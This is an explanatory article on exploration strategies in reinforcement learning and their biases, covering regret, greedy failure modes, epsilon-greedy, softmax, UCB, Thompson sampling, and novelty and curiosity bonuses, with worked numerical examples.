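# Exploration strategies in reinforcement learning and how to test their biases across environments

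## What is exploration in reinforcement learning, and what is an exploration bias?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated room for a robot, or a web shop. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. No one tells the agent which action was right, and it learns only from the consequences of its actions, so the actions it tries limit what it can learn. Exploration means taking actions other than the one that currently looks best, to find out what they lead to. An exploration strategy is the rule that decides when and how the agent does this.

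The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. Many environments run in episodes. In a game, for example, an episode lasts from the opening to the end, and then the agent starts again.

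What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on. For tasks without a fixed end, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after 20 steps adds only about 1.2 to the return. In tasks that do end, one can simply add the rewards up. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy; an action-value function does the same for each action in each state. Many agents learn estimates of these action values, and the action with the highest estimate is the greedy one.

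Regret measures what learning has cost. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, define it over T episodes as

Regret(T) = [V(π\*) − V(π₁)] + [V(π\*) − V(π₂)] + … + [V(π\*) − V(π_T)]

where V(π) is the expected return of a policy π, π\* is the best policy, and π₁, π₂ and so on are the policies the agent actually followed. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent goes on losing as much per episode as it did before. If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

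### Why a greedy agent gets stuck

The multi-armed bandit is the smallest environment that shows the need for exploration. It has a single state and several actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Suppose a bandit has two arms, where arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and both otherwise give nothing. A greedy agent tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average reward so far.

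Arm A gives no reward on its only trial with probability 0.4, and arm B gives a reward on its first trial with probability 0.4, so both happen in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of runs. The agent's average reward is then 0 for A and 1 for B. As the agent keeps pulling B, B's average falls towards 0.4, but it can never reach 0 because it includes the first reward. A's average stays at 0 because the agent never pulls A again. The agent therefore stays with the worse arm forever and loses an average of 0.2 in reward per step, or about 200 over a thousand steps.

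The 16% is an undercount, because both arms fail at first in another 24% of runs. If the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, it keeps tossing until one arm gives a reward, then chooses that arm from then on. That arm is B 40% of the time, which adds 9.6 percentage points. More than a quarter of runs therefore end on the wrong arm, even without counting those in which both arms give a reward at first and A then has a bad streak.

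Foster and Rakhlin use a similar example, with one arm that always gives a reward of ½ and another that gives 1 with probability ¾. The greedy agent gets stuck on the worse arm with probability ¼. They trace this failure to partial feedback. If the environment revealed every arm's reward in every round, the agent would see the better arm's later successes and correct itself without exploring. In an MDP, as Amin and colleagues point out, an action also controls what information can reach the agent later. An agent that gives up on a door after one bad experience therefore misses everything in the rooms behind it, which can be a greater loss than the reward of one arm.

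Greedy agents do not always do badly. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which the greedy agent loses nothing after its first pulls in 81% of runs and misses the best arm in at least 1%, so its regret is linear on average but varies enormously from run to run. Greedy agents can work well when there are many arms. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) attributes this to a kind of "free exploration", and found that greedy agents performed well in simulation even where their theoretical guarantees were not the best possible. Roughly, when an arm gives poor rewards, the agent switches to another, and among hundreds of arms several are nearly as good as the best. For problems with many steps, Foster and Rakhlin acknowledge that it "remains unclear" how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in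 which domains.

### Learning first, or earning while learning

Whether the reward lost through exploration matters depends on what the agent is for. In online learning, every step counts, so regret is the natural measure. In pure exploration, the agent can first try actions without penalty, then outputs one policy, and only that policy is scored. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two trials. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every wrong choice harms a patient. A maker of skin cream, however, tests its formulas before selling any, so a poor formula in testing matters little as long as the one it sells is good. For the second case, the paper uses simple regret, which is the gap between the average payoff of the best arm and that of the arm the agent finally recommends.

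The two goals overlap, because an agent with low regret has mostly pulled good arms, so recommending one of its past pulls at random already gives a decent result. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smaller the regret an agent can guarantee during the trial, the larger its simple regret must be at the end. To keep regret as low as possible in the long run, an agent can pull each inferior arm only about log n times in n rounds (the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9). With so few pulls, an unlucky streak can make the best arm look inferior, and the expected error of the recommendation shrinks no faster than a power of n, whereas it shrinks exponentially for an agent that divides its pulls evenly between the arms. The theorem concerns long runs, and for small or moderate n Bubeck and colleagues found, in theory and in simulation, that strategies with low regret can also give the better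 recommendation.

In an MDP the conflict can be much sharper, because the agent must reach a state before it can learn about it. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, describe a first state with two actions. The better action leads to state 2 with a small probability p and otherwise to state 1, while the worse action always leads to state 2. A good policy must take the right action in both states. An agent that keeps its regret low takes the better action first, so it visits state 2 in only a fraction p of its episodes. If p is 0.01, it needs roughly a hundred times as many episodes to learn the right action in state 2 as an agent that gives up some reward to go there on purpose.

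An agent can also be guaranteed to learn a near-optimal policy and still build up a large total loss. Suppose its policy is guaranteed to be within ε of the best after about 1/ε² poor episodes. The guarantee still allows it to lose ε in every later episode, so its total loss over T episodes can be as high as 1/ε² + εT, up to constants. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) shows that even the best choice of ε gives a bound of order T^(2/3). For a million episodes, that is on the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a bound that grows with the square root of T, which algorithms built for low regret can reach.

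*Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a thought experiment to show that an agent can have low regret while learning very little. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a description of the case, such as a patient's history, before it chooses an action. If the agent could also choose the cases, it could pick one, learn a good action for it, and keep choosing that case. Its regret would be low, but it would know nothing about the other cases. This behaviour would be useless in the setting the paper studies, where the agent learns a policy during a fixed experimental period and the policy is put to use afterwards.

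### Exploration bias and its dimensions

Two agents can reach the same score by trying quite different things, and that difference may decide which of them succeeds in another environment. An exploration bias is a systematic tendency in what an agent tries that persists across environments. Such a bias is not necessarily a fault, and Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) suppose in *When should agents explore?* that the exploratory habits of animals and people encode useful assumptions about the worlds they live in. A habit of trying the nearest unopened door first will work well in some buildings and badly in others.

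The most obvious dimension is how much the agent explores, measured as the share of its steps spent exploring. Pîslar and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari video games and found that this share alone does not predict the score. How long an agent persists with an exploratory plan also matters. Exploring for 10% of a thousand-step episode can mean a hundred separate actions, each undone by the next greedy move, or one continuous period of a hundred steps that reaches somewhere new. Exploratory periods of several steps within an episode did better overall than single exploratory steps or whole episodes of exploration. Timing also mattered. With the amount fixed at 10% and each period at ten steps, they compared evenly spaced periods with periods that began when the agent's predicted rewards failed to match those it received. Agents learned better with the periods triggered by prediction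 errors in the two games they show, Frostbite and Gravitar. Seven games with three runs each is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a single number cannot describe an agent's exploration.

Agents also differ in what they seek out when they explore. Undirected exploration relies on random variation and has no target. Directed exploration targets what the agent does not yet know, such as actions of uncertain value, rarely visited states, or outcomes the agent failed to predict.

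Agents can also differ in how they treat possible losses. One may avoid any action that might end badly, while another that explores at random will repeat an unsafe action as readily as a safe one, a problem that Amin and colleagues note for robots. The sign of the reward can also matter. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models a bandit with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 on average, and another whose arms paid −25, −50 and −75. Every average in the second is 100 lower than in the first, so the gaps between the arms are the same, as is the regret for any sequence of choices. The models nevertheless explored substantially more when the rewards were negative. The paper's explanation is that the models had learned from their training text what rewards normally look like, and that a negative number falls short of that expectation.

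Finally, strategies differ in when the agent stops exploring. The greedy agent with two arms stops after one pull of each. An explore-then-commit agent tries all arms evenly for a set number of rounds, then always pulls the one with the highest average reward. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise, so with a fixed ε it never stops exploring and keeps trying arms that have already proved worthless.

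### Why the name of the strategy does not settle the bias

Exploration bias is a property of the whole agent, so the name of the exploration strategy isn't enough to identify it. The bias also depends on the strategy's settings, how the agent represents what it sees, and its training history.

The simplest exploration biases come from an agent's settings. In Foster and Rakhlin's analysis of bandits, the right ε, the probability of exploring at random, shrinks with the cube root of the run's length, so an agent in a run a thousand times longer should explore at random about a tenth as often. Two ε-greedy agents tuned for runs of very different lengths will therefore behave quite differently in the same environment.

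The learning process itself can produce exploration that nobody designed. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that when agents use neural networks to estimate action values, a handful of learning updates changes the greedy action in a large fraction of states. They hypothesise that this churn works as implicit exploration, and that the random actions of ε-greedy contribute much less than people had assumed. If they are right, part of the exploration that researchers have credited to the strategy was a by-product of training the network. In *An Empirical Study of Exploration Strategies for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Yasui (2020) compared many methods on small test environments and similarly found that the design of the learning algorithm affected the quality of the final policy more than the exploration heuristic did. *Exploitation Is All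 You Need... for Exploration* (2025) hypothesises that an agent trained for reward alone can explore without any exploration strategy, provided that the environment has recurring structure, the agent has a memory, and the horizon is long enough for early tests to increase later reward.

Representation matters because an agent generalises from what it has tried to what looks similar. Yasui notes that when it generalises badly, it forms false beliefs about places it has not seen and spends a long time exploring as a result. Language models are an extreme case because they also react to the names of things. Austin and colleagues kept a three-armed bandit fixed and changed only the labels on the arms. They scored regret from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With meaningless strings of letters and digits as labels, the model Qwen3-32B scored 0.16, close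 to the 0.15 of a standard bandit algorithm. When the worst arm was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its score rose to 0.79. Swapping those two labels brought it down to 0.00. Each arm's reward was fixed, so pulling each arm once would have exposed the false labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was far less affected, with its score rising from 0.15 to 0.27. The study used only ten runs per condition and none of its three models was a frontier system, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the finding that changing the labels could undo exploration even though the formal problem stayed the same.

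The examples a model learns from can also bias its exploration. *CoEx* (2025) uses the term "exploitation bias" for language-model agents whose instructions contain demonstrations of successful runs, which show how to collect reward but give little guidance on how to search for it. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) found that exploratory actions made up 0.10% of the data in expert runs used to train such agents, since an expert who already knows where a product is has no reason to page through the shop. After reinforcement learning, the agents were better at picking an item from the current page, but they pressed "Next" or "Back" so rarely that they had almost no chance to learn what those actions were worth.

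## How do random noise, optimism and posterior sampling choose what to try?

Suppose an agent has pulled the two arms of a bandit 100 times, and every payout is worth 1. Arm A has paid out in 54 of 90 pulls, an average of 0.6, and arm B in 5 of 10, an average of 0.5. A greedy agent pulls A and will not go back to B unless A's average drops below 0.5. But ten pulls are too few to judge B reliably, since an arm that pays out 70% of the time would give five or fewer payouts in ten pulls about 15% of the time. Depending on the agent's exploration strategy, the chance that it tries B on the next pull ranges from 5% to 100%.

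### Random actions around the current best

When an ε-greedy agent acts at random, it usually picks uniformly from all the actions, including the greedy one, so with ε = 0.1 it pulls B with probability 0.1 × ½ = 5%. Some versions pick only from the other actions, as *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) does, which would raise the probability of pulling B to 10%.

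The bias of ε-greedy exploration shows once a task has many steps. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) note that every sequence of k exploratory actions has the same probability, (ε/|A|)^k, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the probability of ten exploratory steps left in a row is 0.025¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁶. A larger ε makes all such sequences more likely but favours none of them, so the agent stays near the path it already prefers. Dabney and colleagues show this on an open grid where the greedy policy moves straight down from the top centre. With ε at 0.5 or below, the agent hardly ever leaves a narrow band around that path, and even an agent that acts entirely at random takes a very long time to reach the bottom corners.

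They also give two reasons why the rule has stayed popular. First, every sequence of actions remains possible, however unlikely, so the agent never rules out a solution. Second, the rule does not depend on what the agent has learned, so a policy damaged by bad exploration does not make later exploration worse.

Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, uses the estimated action values to set the odds. In the form that Amin and colleagues give, the agent takes action a in state s with probability

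π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

where Q(s,a) is the estimated value of the action, the sum runs over all actions b, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. For the two arms with τ = 0.1, the weights are e⁶ and e⁵, so the agent pulls B with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%. At τ = 1 the probability is 48%, and at τ = 0.01 it is below 1 in 20,000. The same temperature can also mean very different things in different tasks. If the payouts were worth 100 instead of 1, the values would be 60 and 50, and at τ = 0.1 the agent would practically never pull B. Amin and colleagues note that choosing the temperature is not straightforward and that people usually lower it during training.

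A softmax agent favours the action with the highest estimated value, but it also often tries actions that look nearly as good and almost never tries ones that look terrible. An ε-greedy agent explores both kinds equally often. Softmax's selectivity is an advantage only as far as the estimates are right.

Entropy regularisation also leads to the softmax rule. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices and is zero when the agent always does the same thing. The agent maximises expected reward plus τ times the entropy. In the example, always pulling A earns 0.6 and no entropy bonus. Pulling A 73% of the time and B 27% earns only 0.573 in expected reward, but the entropy of 0.582 adds 0.058 at τ = 0.1, for a total of 0.631. This mixture is the softmax policy at that temperature, and no other mixture does better. Zhao (2021) also notes this equivalence in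 *An Empirical Study of Model-Free Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Yasui observes that the bonus effectively changes the MDP that the agent is solving. If the agent also counts the bonuses it expects later, it will give up some reward to reach states where several actions are about equally good.

### Noise that lasts longer than one step

The simplest way to reduce dithering is to make random actions last longer. In the method of Dabney and colleagues, the agent still starts exploring with probability ε, but it picks both a random action and a number of times n to repeat it, with probability proportional to 1/n². About 61% of these runs last a single step, and about 6% last ten steps or more. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the chance of starting a run of at least ten steps to the left at any given moment is 0.1 × ¼ × 0.064, or about 1 in 600. Because ε is the probability of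 starting a run and a run can last several steps, the share of steps spent exploring is larger than ε.

The long tail of the distribution of durations matters. Dabney and colleagues tried several distributions on a chain of states where larger rewards lay further along. With short durations, the agent had almost no chance of reaching the larger rewards. With durations spread evenly over a huge range, it explored nearly all the time and hardly used what it had learned. They compare the long-tailed distribution, a compromise between these two, to Lévy flights, a model of foraging in which an animal picks a random direction and usually follows it briefly, but occasionally for a very long time.

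The bias is toward persisting in one direction, and it rests on the assumption that an action has roughly the same effect everywhere. Dabney and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can push against a wall for thousands of steps or walk into a mine that ends the episode. If many actions have the same effect, the agent will drift in that direction.

Robots usually have continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, and the agent explores by adding random numbers to the output of its policy. If the number at each step is independent of the last (white noise), the pushes mostly cancel, and after n steps their sum has typically grown only in proportion to √n. Correlated noise carries part of each push over to the next step:

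x(t+1) = ρ·x(t) + √(1 − ρ²)·ξ(t)

where ξ(t) is fresh noise with a spread of 1 and ρ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With ρ = 0.9, single pushes are as large as before, but over a long stretch their sum is typically √(1.9/0.1), or about 4.4, times as large. Coloured noise achieves a similar effect by fixing how strong slow and fast fluctuations are. The power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, where β = 0 gives white noise, β = 2 gives red noise, which swings slowly and widely, and β = 1 gives pink noise, which lies between them.

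Choosing how long the noise should last involves a trade-off. Amin and colleagues explain that independent noise lets the agent try many variations within an episode, whereas keeping one variation for the whole episode reveals its long-term effect and can take the agent to more varied states.

Noisy networks put the noise into the weights of the neural network instead of the actions. The network computes its action values with the weights

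θ = μ + σ ⊙ ξ

where μ holds the ordinary weights, σ the noise levels, ξ random numbers with mean zero, and ⊙ means multiplication element by element. Training adjusts both μ and σ, so nobody has to set a schedule for the noise. One draw of ξ shifts the values in many states at once, which makes the resulting behaviour more coherent than a separate coin toss in each state. How long it stays coherent depends on the implementation. Zhao describes a new draw after every learning update, while Amin and colleagues class the method with those that keep one draw for an episode.

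Zhao classifies noisy networks as undirected exploration because the agent does not assess which actions would be informative. If the noise gave both arms' estimates a spread of 0.1, B would have the higher estimate in about 24% of draws. But gradient descent sets the noise level, which need not reflect that the agent has pulled B only ten times.

### Optimism about what the agent has not tried

Optimistic agents assume that an option they know little about is good, and act greedily on that assumption. The oldest way to do this is to start all action values too high. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng et al., 2020) gives an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are always 0.1 and 1. A greedy agent whose estimates start at 0 keeps repeating whichever action it takes first.

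Now suppose both estimates start at 2, and each update moves an estimate halfway to the reward received. If the agent takes the poor action first, that action's estimate falls to 1.05. The good action's estimate is still 2, so the agent switches to it and keeps taking it while its estimate falls through 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and 1.06 to 1.03. This is just below 1.05, so the agent tries the poor action again, which lowers that action's estimate to 0.575. From then on, the agent always takes the good action.

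Each update removes a fixed fraction of the excess, so the optimism decays geometrically. Yasui contrasts this with a statistical confidence bound, whose width shrinks like 1/√n after n samples. If each update removes a tenth of the excess, 0.5% remains after 50 updates, while a confidence bound still has 14% of its initial width after 50 samples. When rewards are noisy, the optimism may be gone before the agent has a reliable average.

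Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods tie the optimism to the number of samples instead. The best-known version, UCB1, comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer's *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). The agent pulls every arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest index, which Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives as

index = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

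where t is the number of pulls so far and n the number of pulls of that arm. After 100 pulls, 2 ln t is 9.21, which gives:

- for A, 0.6 + √(9.21/90) = 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92
- for B, 0.5 + √(9.21/10) = 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46

A UCB1 agent therefore pulls B with certainty. If B kept giving a reward half the time, the agent would pull it about 44 times in a row before A's index was higher again.

An index can be high because the arm is good or because the agent knows little about it. Pulling the arm earns reward in the first case and narrows the bound in the second. The logarithm makes an arm's index rise slowly while it goes unpulled, so the agent never stops trying any arm permanently. The rule is therefore biased towards the arms the agent has tried least, which can lose a lot of reward. An index of 1.46 is higher than any possible average for an arm whose rewards are 0 or 1. Cesa-Bianchi states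 that the rule guarantees a regret of at most (8K/Δ) ln n + 5K over n pulls of K arms, where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. For two arms with a gap of 0.1, this is 160 ln n + 10. An agent that always pulled the worse arm would lose only 0.1 per pull, so the guarantee is no better than that until about 16,000 pulls.

In an MDP, bonuses for the actions in the current state are not enough, because the agent may have plenty of data about a corridor and none about the room at its end. Zhao explains that uncertainty about later states has to feed back into the values of the actions that lead there, and many methods do this by adding the bonus to the reward.

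### Why optimism fades in neural networks

A table stores a separate value for each state and action, so the agent can lower one entry and leave the rest high. A neural network computes all its values from shared weights, so an update for one state changes the values of others.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose a single number x describes the state and the estimated value is b + w·x, with b = 3 and w = 0 at the start, so that every state has the optimistic value 3. The agent visits only the state x = 1 and finds that it is worth 0. One step of gradient descent with learning rate 0.25 lowers both b and w by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The estimated value of x = 1 falls to 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5. The estimate for x = 2, which the agent has never visited, falls further, to 2.25 − 1.5 = 0.75, while the estimate for x = −2 rises to 3.75. A greedy agent choosing between x = 1 and x = 2 will now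 return to x = 1, even though it found that state to be worth 0 and has never tried x = 2.

Rashid and colleagues demonstrate the same thing with real networks. They set the output bias of ten networks to 3, so that all started out optimistic, and trained them on the same few data points. Away from those points, the trained networks had very different values. Zhao tried a more thorough remedy, first training each network towards a high constant on 100,000 batches of 256 state-action pairs from all over the environment. Results were disappointing in two environments, and Zhao hypothesises that the optimism still vanished too quickly. The value of a very rewarding action can collapse before the agent has ever tried it, and the agent then ignores it.

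Without such measures, networks usually don't start out optimistic. Common starting weights give values near 0, which is the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative. Subtracting a constant from all rewards can make 0 optimistic, but it doesn't stop the optimism from fading. The version that Zhao discusses also scales rewards by the first non-zero reward the agent receives, which may take a long time to find when rewards are sparse.

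Rashid and colleagues therefore keep the optimism outside the network. Their agent uses the value

Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C / (N(s,a) + 1)^M

where N(s,a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, C is large enough to make an untried action look excellent, and M sets how quickly the bonus shrinks. With M = 2, one visit cuts the bonus to a quarter and nine visits cut it to a hundredth. The agent uses Q⁺ to choose its actions, which draws it to untried ones. It also uses Q⁺ for the next state when it updates its estimates, which draws it back to states where it has not yet tried everything. A bonus added only to the reward cannot guarantee this, because the agent receives it after taking an action, so the value of an untried action depends on how the network happens to generalise. The remedy needs a count for every state and action, however, and in an environment made of camera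 images almost no state occurs twice.

### Acting on one sampled hypothesis

A Thompson sampling agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible values. Once updated with data, this distribution is called the posterior. At every step, the agent draws one value for each arm from these distributions and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

The beta distribution makes this easy for arms that pay 0 or 1. In *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), the agent starts with Beta(1,1), which treats every payout rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It adds 1 to the first parameter after each success and 1 to the second after each failure. Arm A, with 54 successes and 36 failures, has the distribution Beta(55,37), with a mean of 0.598 and a standard deviation of 0.051. Arm B has Beta(6,6), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.139. A's draw minus B's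 has a mean of 0.098 and a standard deviation of √(0.051² + 0.139²) = 0.148. The agent picks B when this difference is negative, which means it is more than 0.098/0.148 = 0.66 standard deviations below its mean. Under a normal approximation, this happens about 25% of the time.

The agent draws a possible payout rate for each arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns that people often mistake this for drawing a possible payout. If it drew a payout of 0 or 1 for each arm and tossed a coin for ties, it would pull B about 45% of the time, and more data would hardly change that.

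Thompson sampling gives each arm the probability that it is the best one, given the data. The tutorial's example with three arms has probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so the agent wastes practically nothing on the middle arm. To see which rules respond to the amount of evidence, suppose that B had paid out 500 times in 1,000 pulls, with the same average as before:

| Strategy | Chance of pulling B next, after 5 payouts in 10 | After 500 payouts in 1,000 |
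|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 27% | 27% |
| UCB1 | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | about 25% | about 3% |

Softmax and Thompson sampling look almost alike in the middle column only because of the temperature chosen here. Thompson sampling and UCB1 are both limited because they ignore what pulling one arm might teach the agent about the others. Information-directed sampling takes this into account.

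In an MDP, a posterior sampling agent draws a whole hypothesis, either a model of the environment or a complete value function, and acts as if it were true, usually for an episode. If the hypothesis predicts a reward behind a distant door, the agent walks all the way there, but it might turn back halfway if it drew a new hypothesis at every step.

Computing the exact posterior is impractical for a large neural network. Bootstrapped DQN replaces it with a group of deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are neural networks trained to estimate action values. Each network learns from a different random selection of the agent's experience. The networks disagree more where they have less data, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of uncertainty. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one network at random and follows that network's greedy policy until the episode ends. The networks usually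 share all but their last few layers to save computation.

Resampling the data produces disagreement only about things the agent has experienced. If it has never received a reward, every selection of its experience contains nothing but zeros. Randomised priors add a source of disagreement that does not depend on data:

Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + β·p_k(s,a)

Here p_k is a network with random weights that never change, β sets its influence, and training adjusts only f_k. In a room the agent has visited and found empty, f_k learns to cancel p_k, so the sum is close to 0. In a room it has never entered, p_1 might give 0.9 and p_2 might give −0.4, so the agent heads for that room in episodes that use network 1 but not in those that use network 2.

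Generalisation is still a problem for this scheme, because training f_k on the rooms the agent has visited also changes its output in rooms it hasn't visited. A random prior also doesn't guarantee optimism. When Zhao reduced the group to a single network, the initial values were neutral or even pessimistic in some runs.

Bootstrapped DQN has a bias toward following one hypothesis for a whole episode, which hurts performance when the hypothesis is bad and the episode has no time limit. Zhao describes agents that could stay stuck in one region until the training budget ran out. Drawing a new network at every step instead helped considerably in environments with pockets the agent had to escape from, but hurt in at least one where it needed to persist.

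## How do novelty and curiosity rewards steer an agent?

The strategies described so far change how an agent chooses among actions. An intrinsic reward, or bonus, changes what the agent tries to maximise. At every step the agent computes a number from the novelty, surprise or variety of what it has just experienced, and adds it to the reward from the environment. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

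total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The coefficient β sets how much task reward the agent will give up for something new. Suppose the agent can either follow a known route that earns a task reward of 1 or enter an unexplored area where the bonuses add up to 5. With β = 0.1, the bonuses are worth 0.5 and the agent keeps to its route, but with β = 0.3 they are worth 1.5 and it enters the new area. The agent barely explores if β is too small, and keeps exploring after it has found the reward if β is too large.

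*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) shrinks the bonus coefficient during training, using β(t) = β₀(1 − κ)^t. At κ = 0.00001, it halves about every 69,000 steps. The size of the bonus also varies between environments and over time, so the same β can give it more or less influence. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) therefore divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary.

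Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compare 24 intrinsic rewards and sort them into three families. Nine are curiosity rewards, which depend on how wrong or uncertain the agent's predictions are, or on how fast they improve. Four are entropy rewards, which depend on how widely the agent spreads its visits. The other eleven are competency rewards, which depend on whether the agent's choices lead to distinguishable outcomes. Keller and colleagues note that some algorithms combine mechanisms from several families. Plain visit counts are not among the 24, but they are the easiest place to start.

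### Counting visits

The usual count bonus is

r = 1/√N(s′)

where N(s′) is the number of times the agent has entered the new state s′, including this time. The bonus is 1 at the first visit, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.1 at the hundredth. A hundred visits to one state earn about 18.6 in total, while one visit to each of a hundred new states earns 100, so the agent does better by moving on.

With camera images, almost every observation is unique, so N is always 1 and the bonus never falls. Hashing groups similar observations and counts the groups. In the version that Kayal and colleagues use, called SimHash, the agent computes

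h(s) = sgn(A·φ(s))

where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the observation, A is a fixed random matrix with k rows, and sgn keeps only the sign of each result. Each observation thus gets a code of k plus or minus signs. With k = 16 there are 65,536 codes. Two descriptions that point in nearly the same direction, 10 degrees apart, share a code about 40% of the time, while two at right angles almost never do. A small k lumps different rooms together, and a large k makes every change of lighting look like a new place.

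Pseudo-counts use a density model, which estimates how likely each observation is given everything the agent has seen. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to an observation before training on it, and ρ′ the probability after training on it once more. If the model behaved like a table of counts, the number of earlier visits would be

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting raises an observation's probability from ρ = 0.02 to ρ′ = 0.0297, its pseudo-count N is about 2. If the sighting hardly changed the probability, N would be much larger. An observation the agent has never seen can have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles ones the agent has seen.

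### Rewarding surprise

An agent can also learn a model that predicts the results of its actions, and use the model's error as the bonus. The error tends to be high where the agent has little experience and to fall as it gains more. Predicting raw pixels works poorly because leaves moving outside a window can produce a larger error than an unopened door.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) instead makes its predictions in a space of learned features, φ. An inverse model receives φ(s) and φ(s′), the features before and after a step, and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this guess pushes φ to keep what the agent's actions affect and to drop the rest. A forward model f then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and the bonus is its squared error:

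r = ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) argues that good features should be compact, contain everything important and stay fixed during training. None of the choices it considers clearly has all three properties. Raw pixels keep everything and stay fixed, but they are not compact. Inverse-model features are compact, but they change as the model learns and may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

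Random network distillation (RND) replaces the prediction of the future with an arbitrary task. A target network f with random weights that never change turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce that list. The bonus is the remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The numbers have no meaning, but f̂ reproduces them well only for observations like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates novelty. If f̂ learned to copy f everywhere, the bonus would disappear from places the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues checked for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained f̂ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on unseen images of that digit fell as the number of examples grew, so it had not simply learned to copy f. The classification of RND is loose, since Keller and colleagues place it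 under curiosity while Yuan and colleagues group it with count-based methods.

Ensemble disagreement uses several forward models and takes the variance of their predictions as the bonus:

r = Var_i[f_i(φ(s), a)]

When several models are trained to predict what happens next, their predictions differ most where there is little data. The same is true of the group of networks in bootstrapped DQN, which predict returns.

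### Spreading visits and learning distinct skills

State entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over states:

H = −Σ d(s) ln d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time spent in s. With four rooms, an agent that spends 97% of its time in one and 1% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. Equal time in all four gives the maximum, 1.39. A policy with high entropy does not guarantee this. An agent that steps left or right at random in a corridor has the highest possible policy entropy, yet it stays near its starting point for a long time.

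One cannot compute d(s) for images, so methods such as RE3 estimate it from distances. RE3 passes each observation through a fixed random network to get an embedding e, finds the k nearest embeddings e₁, e₂, … from past experience, and gives the bonus

r = (1/k) Σ ln(‖e − e_i‖ + 1)

A distance-based novelty bonus is high when the agent's current observation is far from even the nearest past observations. Unlike a prediction error, this bonus can stay high where the agent already predicts everything correctly.

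DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need", belongs to the competency family. At the start of each episode the agent draws a skill z at random, which is just a label, and acts according to that skill until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states and estimates the probability q(z|s′) that the agent is using skill z. The reward is

r = ln q(z|s′) − ln p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the skill. With 50 equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.02. A state that gives nothing away earns 0, and one from which the discriminator is 90% sure of the right skill earns ln(0.9/0.02) = 3.8. The agent therefore learns 50 ways of behaving that lead to recognisably different states.

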